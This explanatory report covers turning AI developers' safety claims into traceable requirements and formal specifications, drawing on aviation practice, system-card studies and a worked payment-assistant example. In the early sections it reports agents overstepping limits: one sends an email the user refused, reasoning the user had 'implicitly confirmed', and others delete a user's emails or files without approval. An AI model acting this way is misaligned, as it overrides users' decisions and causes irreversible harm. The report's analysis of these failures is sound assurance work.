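# Verifying AI developers' safety claims through traceable formal specifications

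## What safety claims, formal specifications and trace links are

AI developers publish statements about how safely their systems behave, and customers, regulators and outside researchers often have to take those statements on trust. One way to make them checkable comes from aviation, where engineers have had to justify safety-critical software to regulators for decades. The AI developer breaks each statement into narrow requirements, restates them in a language with exact mathematical meaning, and records which proofs, tests and logs bear on each one. An outsider can then trace each public statement to its evidence.

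A company that sells a travel-booking assistant might announce that the assistant "never makes a payment without the user's approval". *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) sketches rules for such an assistant, which may search for flights freely but may charge a card only after explicit confirmation. What would an outsider need in order to believe the company's announcement?

Agents that usually ask permission sometimes fail to, so a good demonstration would not be enough. *No Attack Required* (2026) reports 26 deployed agent "skills" (packages that equip an AI agent for a particular service) that broke their own specifications in response to ordinary requests. In one case, an agent drafted an email and showed the user a summary to confirm. The user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had "implicitly confirmed" by supplying the subject and body earlier.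 If a payment assistant reasoned this way, its developer could still insist that the user had approved the payment. The outsider therefore first needs a fixed meaning for "approval".

The outsider also needs records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses an agent, OpenClaw, that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. She said this happened because the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. If the software around the model had stored her consent as structured data, and the agent had deleted the emails through structured tool calls, an investigator could have identified each unapproved deletion as a violation. When consent is recorded only in a chat message, the investigator has to interpret the conversation to work out what the user approved.

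### The basic terms

A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model or system has or lacks some safety-relevant property. A requirement is one sentence saying what a system shall or shall not do, narrow enough for a reviewer to judge whether it is met. The announcement about payments is a claim that may take several requirements to cover.

A formal specification restates a requirement in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can check it. *Soteria* (2026), a system for holding AI agents to policies, includes 24 specifications for an airline's customer-service agent. Each appears first as a policy in English and then as a first-order formula, a statement built from phrases such as "for every", "there exists", "and" and "not". The formulas apply to execution traces. An execution trace is the time-ordered list of events in one run of a system, for example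 that the agent looked up the reservation, checked that the passenger had not yet flown, and cancelled the booking. In this style, the payment requirement would read something like "for every payment in the run, there exists an earlier approval of it by the user", and a computer can decide whether a given list of events satisfies it.

An evidence record is the stored result of a proof, test, inspection or log check, with its date, the system version and the verdict. Its value depends heavily on what the system logged. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes another incident, in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's path wrong and ran a command that erased files in the user's home directory. A developer can require approval for that exact command, but no one could tell from the logged approval which files the command was going to delete, or whether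 the user had agreed to lose each of them.

An assurance case adds reasoning to the evidence records. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use, and engineers call it a safety case when the subject is safety. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists five components of a good case: claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. An assumption here is a statement that the case relies on without arguing for it. A case for the payment assistant might assume that the person tapping "approve" is the account holder. Holloway and Graydon note that a common definition requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". They leave those adjectives out because a document can be presented as a good safety case but prove on inspection to have none of these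 qualities.

A third-party auditor carries out the inspection. Such an auditor is independent of the developer and checks the developer's claims, usually with access to non-public material.

### Meeting the wrong specification

Verification means checking that a system satisfies its specification, while validation means checking that the specification matches what people intended. People outside engineering often confuse the two, but a system can pass one check and fail the other.

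Suppose a shop wants a program to sort its list of orders by date, and the programmer specifies that in the output, for every position *i* except the last, date(*i*) ≤ date(*i* + 1). A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this formula for every possible input, because an empty list has no neighbouring items that could be out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this, even though the program discards the shop's orders. The specification lacked a second clause requiring the output to contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as before. Someone had to compare the formula with what the shop wanted to find this gap, because more verification would only have confirmed that the program satisfies the formula as written.

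Holloway and Graydon describe the same danger in aircraft. If the requirements given to the programmers poorly reflect what the aircraft needs, the program can meet every requirement and still not do its job.

### Following a requirement in both directions

Once a claim has been turned into requirements, formulas, code and tests, someone has to keep track of which belongs to which. Software engineers were discussing this problem in the 1970s, and by the 1980s several development standards required them to keep traceability information, according to *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016). In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein pointed out that engineers had no common definition of traceability and proposed one. They defined requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. That life runs from the requirement's origins, through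 development and specification, to deployment and use, and includes every round of revision.

*Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability* uses "forward" tracing to mean following a requirement to the design and code that implement it, and "backward" tracing to mean following it to its sources. For the payment assistant, the backward trace should end at the sentence the company published, and the forward trace should end at the software that stops an unapproved charge.

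A trace link is a recorded, typed connection between two items. "Typed" means that the link includes the relation between the items, as in "this test verifies that requirement". (Trace links are unrelated to execution traces.) The most common way to store links is a traceability matrix, a table with a column for each kind of item. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, engineers fill in the matrix from left to right as a project advances, which extends the forward trace, and anyone can start from a test case and read leftwards to find the requirement behind it. If the links are in a database, the reader can run traceability queries on them, such as "which requirements have no passing evidence?"

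Keeping trace links accurate is harder than creating them. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a study of 55 practitioners, who still widely regarded tracing as costly manual work. It also notes that in the usual tools a programmer can delete the function that implements a requirement without triggering a warning.

### How aviation uses the links

The best-developed use of traceability is in DO-178C, the guidance that manufacturers follow to show that aircraft software is acceptable. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published the first version in 1982 and the current one in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. How much a manufacturer has to show depends on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. This sets the software's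 level, from A, the most demanding, to E, which has no objectives.

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), Level A requires links in both directions between system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code, with tests linked in as well. In an invented example, the system requirement is that the aircraft shall warn the crew when it is close to the ground with its wheels up. The high-level software requirement might be that the software shall sound an alarm when the height is below 500 feet and any wheel is not locked down. The low-level requirement would name the function, its inputs and the exact comparison it makes, because DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write the code "without further information". The source code would implement that function, and a test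 would give it a height of 400 feet with one wheel unlocked and check for the alarm.

A trace link can take a very simple form. According to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), it is typically a comment above a function that gives the requirement's identification number, which an engineer looks up and types in by hand.

Tracing forwards reveals requirements that nobody implemented. If the reviewer starts from the wheels-up warning and finds no code, the programmers have probably forgotten it. If there is code but no test, nobody has shown that the warning works. Tracing backwards reveals code that nobody asked for, such as a routine that silences the alarm after ten seconds but has no requirement above it. Zietsman notes that such extraneous code counts against the applicant in certification even if it functions correctly. Nobody has assessed whether the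 unrequested behaviour is safe. The equivalent in a payment assistant would be a second route to the bank, left over from an old feature, that skips the approval step.

Some items legitimately have no parent. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that low-level requirements often come from design decisions, and so correspond to nothing in the layer above. In aviation, these are called derived requirements, and the software developers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

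Aravantinos and Diehl treat a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. Tracing makes engineers think about why a piece of code exists and gives an assessor a place to look, but even a complete set of links does not demonstrate that the code does what the requirements demand. Holloway and Graydon found a related gap when they tried to write out the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case. For Level D, the least critical software that still has objectives, manufacturers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them. Holloway and Graydon could find no explanation in the guidance or its supporting document of why showing all of this is sufficient. The approach relies to a fair extent on engineering experience.

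### How the idea reached AI

By 2020 dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) draws a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind it, not its publicity about safety. The report proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be proved false and open to evidence and argument about how likely they are to be true.

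Brundage and colleagues give examples of developers' promises that vary widely in how easily they can be checked. An auditor could investigate "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified," but not a promise to act in line with society's interests, at least not without a lot of prior work on what it means. They thought that such vagueness, together with the scarcity of public information, was perhaps the most critical obstacle to checking claims. They recommended research into third-party auditing and standards for audit trails, and pointed to the assurance-case notations already used in safety-critical industries. They also cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

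Brundage and colleagues use "verify" loosely to mean gathering evidence that makes a claim more or less likely. Formal verification is the narrower task of trying to prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, that a system meets its specification. Checking a developer's claim about an AI product usually involves both.

The aviation scheme cannot be applied to AI unchanged, because a trained neural network has no line of code that implements a given requirement, and developers write most rules for AI agents in ordinary prose. Zietsman observes that aviation code can be tested objectively against its requirements because the two share a formal basis, which natural-language rules lack. Formal specifications are meant to supply that basis, at least for rules that can be formalized. Kumar and Jha add that whenever the software blocks an action, the log should record the version of the specification,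 the clause that applied, and the authority responsible for it.

### The whole chain

The chain starts with a claim, followed by a requirement, a formal specification, evidence and a verdict. Trace links connect each item to the ones before and after it, so an auditor can start from the company's announcement and work down, or start from a failed test and work up to the announcement it undermines.

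Computers are most useful in the middle of the chain. Given a specification and a proof, a proof checker can confirm each step. A short program can compare an execution trace with a specification and report every event that broke the rule, and a run-time monitor can apply the same rule to each action of a running system and block or log violations. A computer can also check whether, for example, every requirement has a passing evidence record and that record concerns the version now on sale. But these record checks don't establish that a link is apt, so a query will count a test of refunds if an engineer has labelled it as verifying the approval requirement.

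People have to check the ends of the chain. They must decide whether the requirements cover what a customer would reasonably take the claim to mean, and whether the formula means the same as the requirement. Software gives only partial help with the second decision. The compiler in Kumar and Jha's design, for example, would detect policies that conflict with one another, but that check would not catch the error in the formula for the shop's orders, which was consistent but wrong.

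Reaching a verdict from the evidence also requires judgement. Aviation distinguishes between evidence that is present and evidence that is adequate, and Zietsman wants AI developers to do the same. Adequate evidence demonstrates the property in question under the conditions in which the claim applies. Ten thousand logged payments, each with an approval before it, would all satisfy the payment formula. An auditor would still want to know what causes the system to write "approved" in the log, and whether an agent's belief that the user had implicitly confirmed is enough.

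## Turning a published claim into requirements that can be checked

Developers publish many of their safety claims in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its behaviour, test results and safeguards. A card can run to more than 200 pages of results, plans and descriptions of tests, with few requirements among them. Before anyone can write a formula or attach a proof, someone has to work out what the developer has committed to.

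The auditor or the developer first collects the claims, then splits each into single requirements, defines the ambiguous words, writes down the scope and assumptions, and sorts the requirements by subject.

### Collecting the claims

Claims can be hard to distinguish from other statements. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 system cards that deal with self-harm, violence and bias. Software picked out 178 candidate statements, and three researchers judged each one against written rules, which left 56 claims. Under these rules, claims are statements that the model shows some behaviour or achieved some result, and descriptions of how the developer trained it. Plans, advice to users and descriptions of a benchmark do not count.

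The three researchers rarely disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The software missed five of the 15 relevant sections, so an auditor who wants to find every claim still has to read the whole card.

Some claims are only implied. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, points out that a table or scorecard can lead readers to infer that a risk is under control. The auditor can write out that inference and ask the developer to confirm or disown it.

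### Splitting the payment claim

The published claim that the travel assistant "never makes a payment without the user's approval" needs to be split into several requirements, one for each of the different reasons a customer could complain of an unapproved payment. In the examples below, a traveller has approved a payment of €180 to an airline.

| | Requirement | A payment that breaks only this requirement |
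|---|---|---|
| R1 | The assistant shall make a payment only if the user has approved its payee and amount. | The assistant charges €240 ten seconds later. |
| R2 | The assistant shall make a payment only if the approval came at most 60 seconds before. | The assistant charges €180 the next morning, when the traveller has already booked elsewhere. |
| R3 | The assistant shall not mislead the user about what the user is approving. | The assistant charges €180 at once, but it had described a non-refundable ticket as refundable. |

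The split matters because the three requirements need different evidence. A log in which every payment follows a matching approval within a minute supports R1 and R2 but has almost no bearing on R3. If the claim had not been split, an engineer could have used that log to mark the whole claim as passed.

The 60-second limit does not come from the announcement. Someone had to choose a limit, because without one the assistant could charge the card months after an approval. Another company might reasonably have chosen five minutes, so the record should list the 60 seconds as an interpretation of the claim and name the person who chose it.

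### Defining the words and stating the scope

In R1, "approved" might mean that the user tapped a button on a screen showing the payee and the amount. Under this definition, earlier messages would not count as approval, although the email agent treated them as implied confirmation. "Payment" needs a definition too, since a hotel may place a temporary hold on a card without taking money. "Mislead" is the hardest of the three to define. A false statement about refunds misleads the user, but people will disagree about whether a baggage fee that appears only in small print does.

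The definition of a term can determine which evidence counts toward a requirement. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues had to decide whether a test for social bias was relevant to the requirement that GPT-5 deceive users less often. OpenAI's system card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A biased answer can be unfair without misrepresenting either, so they did not link the test to the requirement.

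Khuu and colleagues also labelled each definition as "defined" if it came from the card, or "interpreted" if they had supplied it. An auditor should keep such labels, because a developer can fairly reject an outsider's interpretation but not its own definition. Substituting each definition back into its requirement also helps. One requirement on the list concerns the planning or execution of violent attacks, but the annotators had defined a violent attack as collecting information for planning one, which, read literally, leaves out the attack itself.

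A requirement's scope is the set of versions, products and situations it covers. Moshood and colleagues quote a statement from the Claude Opus 4.8 card, in a passage about a bias benchmark, that the model's behaviour "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". They read this as a general claim about the model, so they counted a list of ethnic slurs it produced in another test as a counterexample. Anthropic could reply that the statement applied only to the benchmark's questions. Both readings are defensible, and a phrase specifying the scope would have shown which one was meant.

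For the payment assistant, the scope might cover every charge made through the company's app, but not bookings that its staff make by telephone. The assumptions include that the account holder is the person who taps "approve" and that the clocks recording approvals and payments agree.

### Sorting requirements by subject

R1 and R2 are about software actions, so the program around the model can store each approval and compare it with each charge, regardless of what the model wrote. R3 is about model outputs, so a checker has to collect what the assistant told users and judge whether it was misleading.

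Other requirements concern the developer's own process, and prompting the model reveals little about those. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (Chan, GovAI) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message) led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. xAI's risk framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures to prevent such changes. A perfect test result for Grok on one day could not have shown that nobody would alter its prompt the next. An auditor would need to see who can edit the prompt and who reviews the edits.

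Requirements about a model's internal aims, such as not wanting to deceive anyone, are the hardest to check. OpenAI's definition of deception is partly of this kind. An auditor can compare what the model reported doing with a log of what it did, but cannot determine its internal reasoning from the finished answer. The parts of the definition about actions and internal reasoning should therefore become separate requirements.

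Moshood and colleagues found that outsiders could test only 29 of their 56 claims by sending prompts to the model. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders could not reproduce, six concerned a single component in isolation, and three were ones no prompt could objectively confirm or contradict. An auditor with access to the company's records might still be able to check some of these.

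Even for a testable claim, someone has to decide what would count as failure. One claim in the study was that models "will, without extensive jailbreaks, occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.) Getting the model to comply would confirm this claim but refute a claim that the model refuses. The researchers judged that a change from refusal to compliance would be evidence against only 11 of the 29 testable claims.

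### What the GPT-5 system card yielded

Khuu and colleagues give the most detailed account of applying the procedure to a real system card, the roughly 60-page one that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators, one experienced in AI safety practice and the other in machine learning, looked for statements about what the system could or could not do, or about threats that OpenAI had mitigated. They then met with a third expert, a specialist in requirements and safety-critical systems, for about ten hours over three weeks to agree on a list.

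This produced 74 claims. From each claim, the annotators inferred the requirement it seemed meant to satisfy. The group then merged similar requirements and reworded unclear ones, leaving 22 requirements, all implicit in the card.

The claims were very unevenly spread across the requirements. Twenty-nine (39%) concerned a single requirement, that GPT-5 show little or no chemical or biological capability. Only one concerned the requirement "GPT-5 shall be fair". It was the result of BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias, and the card did not define fairness or list the dimensions it covered. Support for multiple languages also had only one claim. An outsider therefore has almost nothing to examine on fairness or language support. However, these counts do not measure how strong the evidence is, and weapons may well deserve more pages than translation.

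One requirement was for GPT-5 to "include ongoing research" into users' emotional dependence and distress. Khuu and colleagues criticised it for describing an intention rather than a measurable behaviour, and found no evidence in the card that directly supported it. It is also written as a requirement on GPT-5, but only OpenAI can carry out the research, so it belongs with the requirements on the developer's process.

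Seven claims each supported the same eight requirements, which included resistance to jailbreaks, protection of personal information and refusal to help with violent attacks. Khuu and colleagues estimate that a change to one claim could affect up to ten requirements. If OpenAI corrected one of these claims, an auditor would have to recheck nearly half the list. Three requirements, including the chemical and biological one, also depended on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate policy on severe risks, so the auditor would have to read that too.

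The study covers only one system card, so its findings may not hold for others, although Khuu and colleagues say the findings fit their earlier work on cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A more serious limit is that outsiders inferred the requirements and nobody at OpenAI confirmed them. One requirement is that GPT-5 shall "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI probably never set itself that goal, because under its framework, as Samadi describes it, AI self-improvement is a risk that calls for safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Khuu and colleagues recommend interviewing the people who write system cards. An auditor who extracts requirements should also show them to the developer before testing anything against them.

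### What the justification diagrams exposed

Khuu and colleagues drew justification diagrams to show how the evidence is supposed to support each requirement, which a list of requirements does not show. These diagrams use a simple notation for arguments that Thomas Polacsek introduced in 2016. The conclusion is at the top, the strategies for reaching it are in the middle, and the evidence for each strategy is at the bottom. The fairness diagram has three boxes: "GPT-5 is fair" rests on "Benchmarking model biases", which rests on "BBQ benchmark result". Without the benchmark result, the strategy has no support and the reader cannot reach the conclusion.

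The diagram for chemical and biological capability was much larger. Khuu and colleagues gave each its own branch and found that the two had quite different support. The chemical branch relied on a single assessment against a threshold and on the conclusion that OpenAI's safeguards work. The biological branch also relied on the safeguards, but added three strategies for assessing "bio uplift", meaning how much the model could help someone with dangerous biological work. Because OpenAI's card discusses the two together, a reader could easily assume that OpenAI had examined both dangers equally thoroughly.

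Half the evidence in the diagram concerned the safeguards, and both branches depended on them. If the safeguards failed, the chemical branch would have only its threshold assessment left. This evidence also doesn't match the requirement that GPT-5 "exhibit little to no" dangerous capability, because safeguards only limit what users can get out of a system. A very capable model behind a good filter would meet the requirement only if "exhibit" refers to what users see. An auditor would do better to write separate requirements for the model's capability and the filter.

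Other parts of the argument relied on people and tests that outsiders could not examine. The card mentions a campaign with 12 independent experts who have PhDs but does not name them, and much of the sensitive benchmark material is confidential. Khuu and colleagues accept that OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the names, but note that it gave no explanation.

A diagram can be complete and still unconvincing. One strategy was to evaluate how much GPT-5 helps expert users with biology, and its only evidence was that these users have a specific model. This fills the evidence box but doesn't show how much the model helps them. The fairness diagram also has no gaps, but its evidence is a single benchmark, which few people would accept as proof of fairness.

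### Comparative and absolute claims

Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. For example, it must hallucinate less often than they did and be at least as resistant to jailbreaks. These requirements commit a developer to matching or improving on earlier models rather than meeting an absolute standard.

Suppose the travel company makes a comparative claim that its assistant is "safer than the previous model", meaning that unapproved payments are rarer, and an absolute claim that at most one payment in 100,000 is unapproved. If the new assistant reduced unapproved payments from 40 to 20 per 100,000, only the comparative claim would be true. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per 100,000 would make the comparative claim false, but the absolute claim would still be true.

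To support the comparative claim, the company must name the earlier version, choose a measure and run the same test on both versions, but the claim sets no limit on how many customers lose money. The absolute claim sets a limit regardless of how the old assistant performed. For that claim, the company must state the conditions in which it holds and collect enough evidence to support so low a rate. The original announcement is stricter still, because a single unapproved payment would make "never" false.

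According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers often have no settled standard to test an AI system against, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. But many of those baselines were never formally certified. A comparison with an unsafe baseline may show improvement without showing that the new system is safe enough.

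The phrase "previous models" is also too vague for an auditor, who needs to know exactly which models it covers. Outsiders can repeat a comparison only while they can still use the older model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left API access unchanged at the time.

The chemical and biological requirement combines both kinds of claim. Under it, a model must have "little to no" capability and also show "similar or lower performance than previous models". If an earlier model was already dangerous, a new one could meet the second condition by matching it and still fail the first.

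### Wording rules and what they miss

Engineers have rules for catching sentences like that one. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) publishes a guide to writing requirements, which tells writers to express one thought per sentence, to name whoever must act, and to avoid vague words and escape clauses such as "where possible". The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) supplies five sentence patterns:

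- **Always:** The assistant shall show the total price in the user's currency.
- **After an event:** When the user taps "cancel", the assistant shall discard the pending payment.
- **During a state:** While the user is offline, the assistant shall start no payments.
- **With an optional feature:** Where the customer has the business version, the assistant shall copy each approval to the employer.
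- **After something goes wrong:** If the bank rejects a charge, then the assistant shall tell the user.

Such patterns make it harder to leave out the trigger or the party responsible, and software such as VNVSPEC can apply some wording rules automatically. Another requirement from the GPT-5 study is that the model "incorporate a proper safeguard architecture", and a reviewer following the INCOSE guide would object to "proper". "GPT-5 shall be fair" fits the first EARS pattern, but nobody can test it until someone defines "fair".

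The patterns also lose information. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, tried to rewrite ten model cards (shorter documents about a single model) and ten dataset descriptions as requirements. EARS captured between 37% and 79% of the relevant sentences in each document. One dataset's creators wrote that it was "believed to be more representative", but EARS allows only the verb "shall", which removes the doubt. Limitations were awkward to express. Meta disclosed in its Llama 2 card that testing had been only in English. Rewriting this as "the model shall be tested in multiple languages" would replace the admission with a requirement that the card did not contain.

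Peng and colleagues had more success with Volere, a longer template with room for assumptions, risks, dependencies and open issues. It captured all the relevant information, though its categories were too general for machine learning. An auditor should therefore record doubts and limitations next to each requirement instead of forcing them into its wording.

A requirement can follow every wording rule and still be the wrong one. R2, for example, would be just as well formed if it allowed 60 hours instead of 60 seconds.

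### Behaviour documents as a second source

System cards mostly describe what a developer has tested. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and these contain many rules that an auditor can turn into requirements. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The latest update in its release notes, dated 18 August 2026, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Anthropic announced the current approach to its document in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026).

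Both companies present these documents as goals for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI does not claim its current models follow the Model Spec perfectly, and that the Spec's writers usually aim up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude may not always live up to it, and Anthropic commits to being open about departures, for example in its system cards. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

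An auditor should therefore record whether each requirement came from a claim or from an aim. If a model breaks a rule in the Model Spec, it has missed OpenAI's target, but OpenAI has not necessarily made a false statement. The record should also distinguish hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users or the companies building on the model can change. A requirement based on a default needs an exception for cases where one of them has changed it.

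Adopting a developer's rule unchanged can weaken a requirement. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has required agents to act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, "explicit or implicit", including the permitted actions and costs. An agent that inferred from a conversation that the user had agreed to a hotel deposit could pay it without breaking this rule. The payment would still break R1, which requires approval of the exact payee and amount. Evidence that a model follows the Model Spec would therefore not by itself support the travel company's claim.

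OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can recognise it as clearly following or breaking them. It notes that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure by that standard. Chan wants developers to report results for narrower rules. For example, "be honest and transparent" divides into rules such as "do not lie" and "express uncertainty", and a single score for honesty could hide a failure on one of them.

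Outsiders often cannot tell whether a stated behaviour has been evaluated. Chan gives an example similar to the payment assistant. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discusses sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can affect) and avoiding actions that destroy data. It does not clearly evaluate whether the agent pauses for clarification or approval when it should, although that is part of acting within an agreed scope. Someone who saw the tests on destroyed data might assume they also covered approvals.

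Chan proposes that for every behaviour in such a document, the system card should either report an evaluation or explain why there is none. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Even with a test for every rule, some failures would be easy to miss. Tests may be too short to catch safeguards that weaken over a very long conversation, and users may not notice that a model has manipulated them.

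Chan warns that pressure to report good results might lead developers to make difficult rules vaguer or leave them out. OpenAI publishes a changelog for the Model Spec, so an auditor can at least compare versions and ask why a rule was loosened or removed.

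## Writing the formal specification and testing whether it means what was intended

The next step is to restate R1 and R2 in a formal language. R1 allows a payment only if the user has approved its payee and amount, and R2 allows it only within 60 seconds of that approval. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss, because a checker applies a wrong formula the same way it applies a correct one. R3, which forbids misleading the user, has no adequate formal statement and stays in English.

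### Choosing a language

People without training in logic will find restricted English the easiest to read. It looks like ordinary prose, but its grammar is fixed and each sentence has one exact meaning. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses a restricted English called FRETish, in which the payment requirements might become "The assistant shall always satisfy if pay then matching_confirmation". "The assistant" is the component that must comply, "always" is the timing, and the rest is the response. A writer can also add a scope, such as a mode of operation, and a condition that triggers the requirement.

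FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. It also gives the writer a fuller explanation in English, a diagram, and a simulator that shows when the requirement holds as the writer changes the inputs (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*).

Writers need this help because some familiar words have unexpected meanings in FRETish. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues explain in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft* that a condition starting with "when" takes effect only at the moment it becomes true. Suppose the payment requirement were "When pay the assistant shall immediately satisfy matching_confirmation". If the assistant made two payments in a row, "pay" would become true at the first and still be true at the second, so the requirement would not cover the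 second. Leaving out the timing is also risky, because FRET then defaults to "eventually", and a confirmation that arrived after the payment would satisfy the requirement.

The FRETish sentence is short partly because the variable "matching_confirmation" stands for most of the meaning. FRETish has logical and arithmetic symbols but no phrase for "for every payment", so another program has to decide whether a confirmation matches and set that variable. An auditor who approved the sentence without reading that program would not have checked how it decides what counts as a match, which is most of the requirement.

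*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses a different restricted English, CLEAR, in a project for the US defence research agency DARPA to speed up software certification. A CLEAR requirement describes a component as a state machine, which sets out how the component responds to each input in each state. For the payment assistant, the states might be "waiting for approval", "approved" and "paid". The team generated tests and their expected results from these requirements, and tried the method on a fail-safe module for a small rotorcraft. CLEAR therefore suits a developer who wants to generate tests from the same text that people read.

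Lean, at the other extreme, is a language for stating theorems and proving them so that a computer can check every step. A developer can use it to define almost any concept precisely and to prove that a function behaves correctly for every possible input. But someone has to produce the proof, and few people at a travel company could read the theorem.

Lean checks proofs strictly, but it does not check whether a statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for any natural numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still compiles it. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more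 dangerous, because it may have an easy proof.

Temporal logic is the natural choice for R1 and R2 because they concern the order of events in a log, and a program can check a temporal formula against a log directly. The developer can still keep a FRETish version for customers and managers to read.

### Two formulas for the payment claim

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The payment formulas need these:

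- **G** ("always"): at every point in the run.
- **O** ("once"): now or at some earlier point.
- **O≤60**: now or at some point in the last 60 seconds.
- **Y** ("yesterday"): at the point just before this one.

The arrow → means "if … then", ∀ means "for every", and ¬ means "not". The event *confirm* is the user's tap on the approval button, as defined for R1.

Formula A is a first attempt:

G (pay → O confirm)

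It requires that some confirmation comes before every payment. Formula B has two clauses, in which *i* is the payment's identifier, *p* the payee and *a* the amount:

G ∀*i*, *p*, *a* (pay(*i*, *p*, *a*) → O≤60 confirm(*i*, *p*, *a*))

G ∀*i* (pay(*i*) → ¬ Y O pay(*i*))

The first clause requires that the user confirmed each payment's identifier, payee and amount in the 60 seconds before it. In the second, pay(*i*) means any payment with identifier *i*, whatever the payee or amount, so the clause forbids the assistant from using an identifier twice.

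The formulas give different verdicts on several short runs, all with the same payee:

| Run | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm payment 1 for €80, pay it | Accepts | Accepts |
| Confirm payment 1 for €80, pay it, then pay payment 2 for €800 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Confirm payment 1 for €80, pay it the next morning | Accepts | Rejects |
| Confirm payment 1 for €80, pay it twice | Accepts | Rejects |
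| Search for flights, pay nothing | Accepts | Accepts |

In the second run, a program checking A reaches the €800 payment, searches back for any confirmation, and finds the one for €80. A program checking B searches the last 60 seconds for a confirmation of payment 2 for €800, finds none, and reports a violation.

Once the user has confirmed anything, formula A permits every later payment in the run. A careful person could still write A, because "The assistant shall not pay until the user has confirmed" sounds like a fair version of the company's claim, and A is a reasonable translation of that sentence.

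Writing B also showed that R1 and R2 leave open whether one approval can cover two payments. Two charges of €180, ten seconds apart, could both match the payee and amount that the user approved a few seconds earlier. The second clause of B prevents this by making each approval valid for only one payment. Like the 60-second limit, this is an interpretation and should be recorded as one.

An assistant that never pays for anything satisfies both formulas, because there is no payment for the "if" to apply to. That is correct as far as the claim goes, since the company promised only that it would not pay without approval. A customer also wants the flight, so the developer might add that the assistant shall make each confirmed payment within 30 seconds. Using F≤30 for "at some point in the next 30 seconds", the formula is:

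G ∀*i*, *p*, *a* (confirm(*i*, *p*, *a*) → F≤30 pay(*i*, *p*, *a*))

### Drafting specifications with language models

Few travel companies employ anyone who could write formula B. Language models can now produce a first draft, but their success rate varies greatly by task. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan surveyed the field in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* and found that models are more reliable on short assertions about one point in a program than on full contracts, which set out what a function needs and guarantees. One tool, AssertLLM, got 89% of its assertions about hardware designs right. Full contracts for Java programs often failed in the verification software, even when they looked right to a reader.

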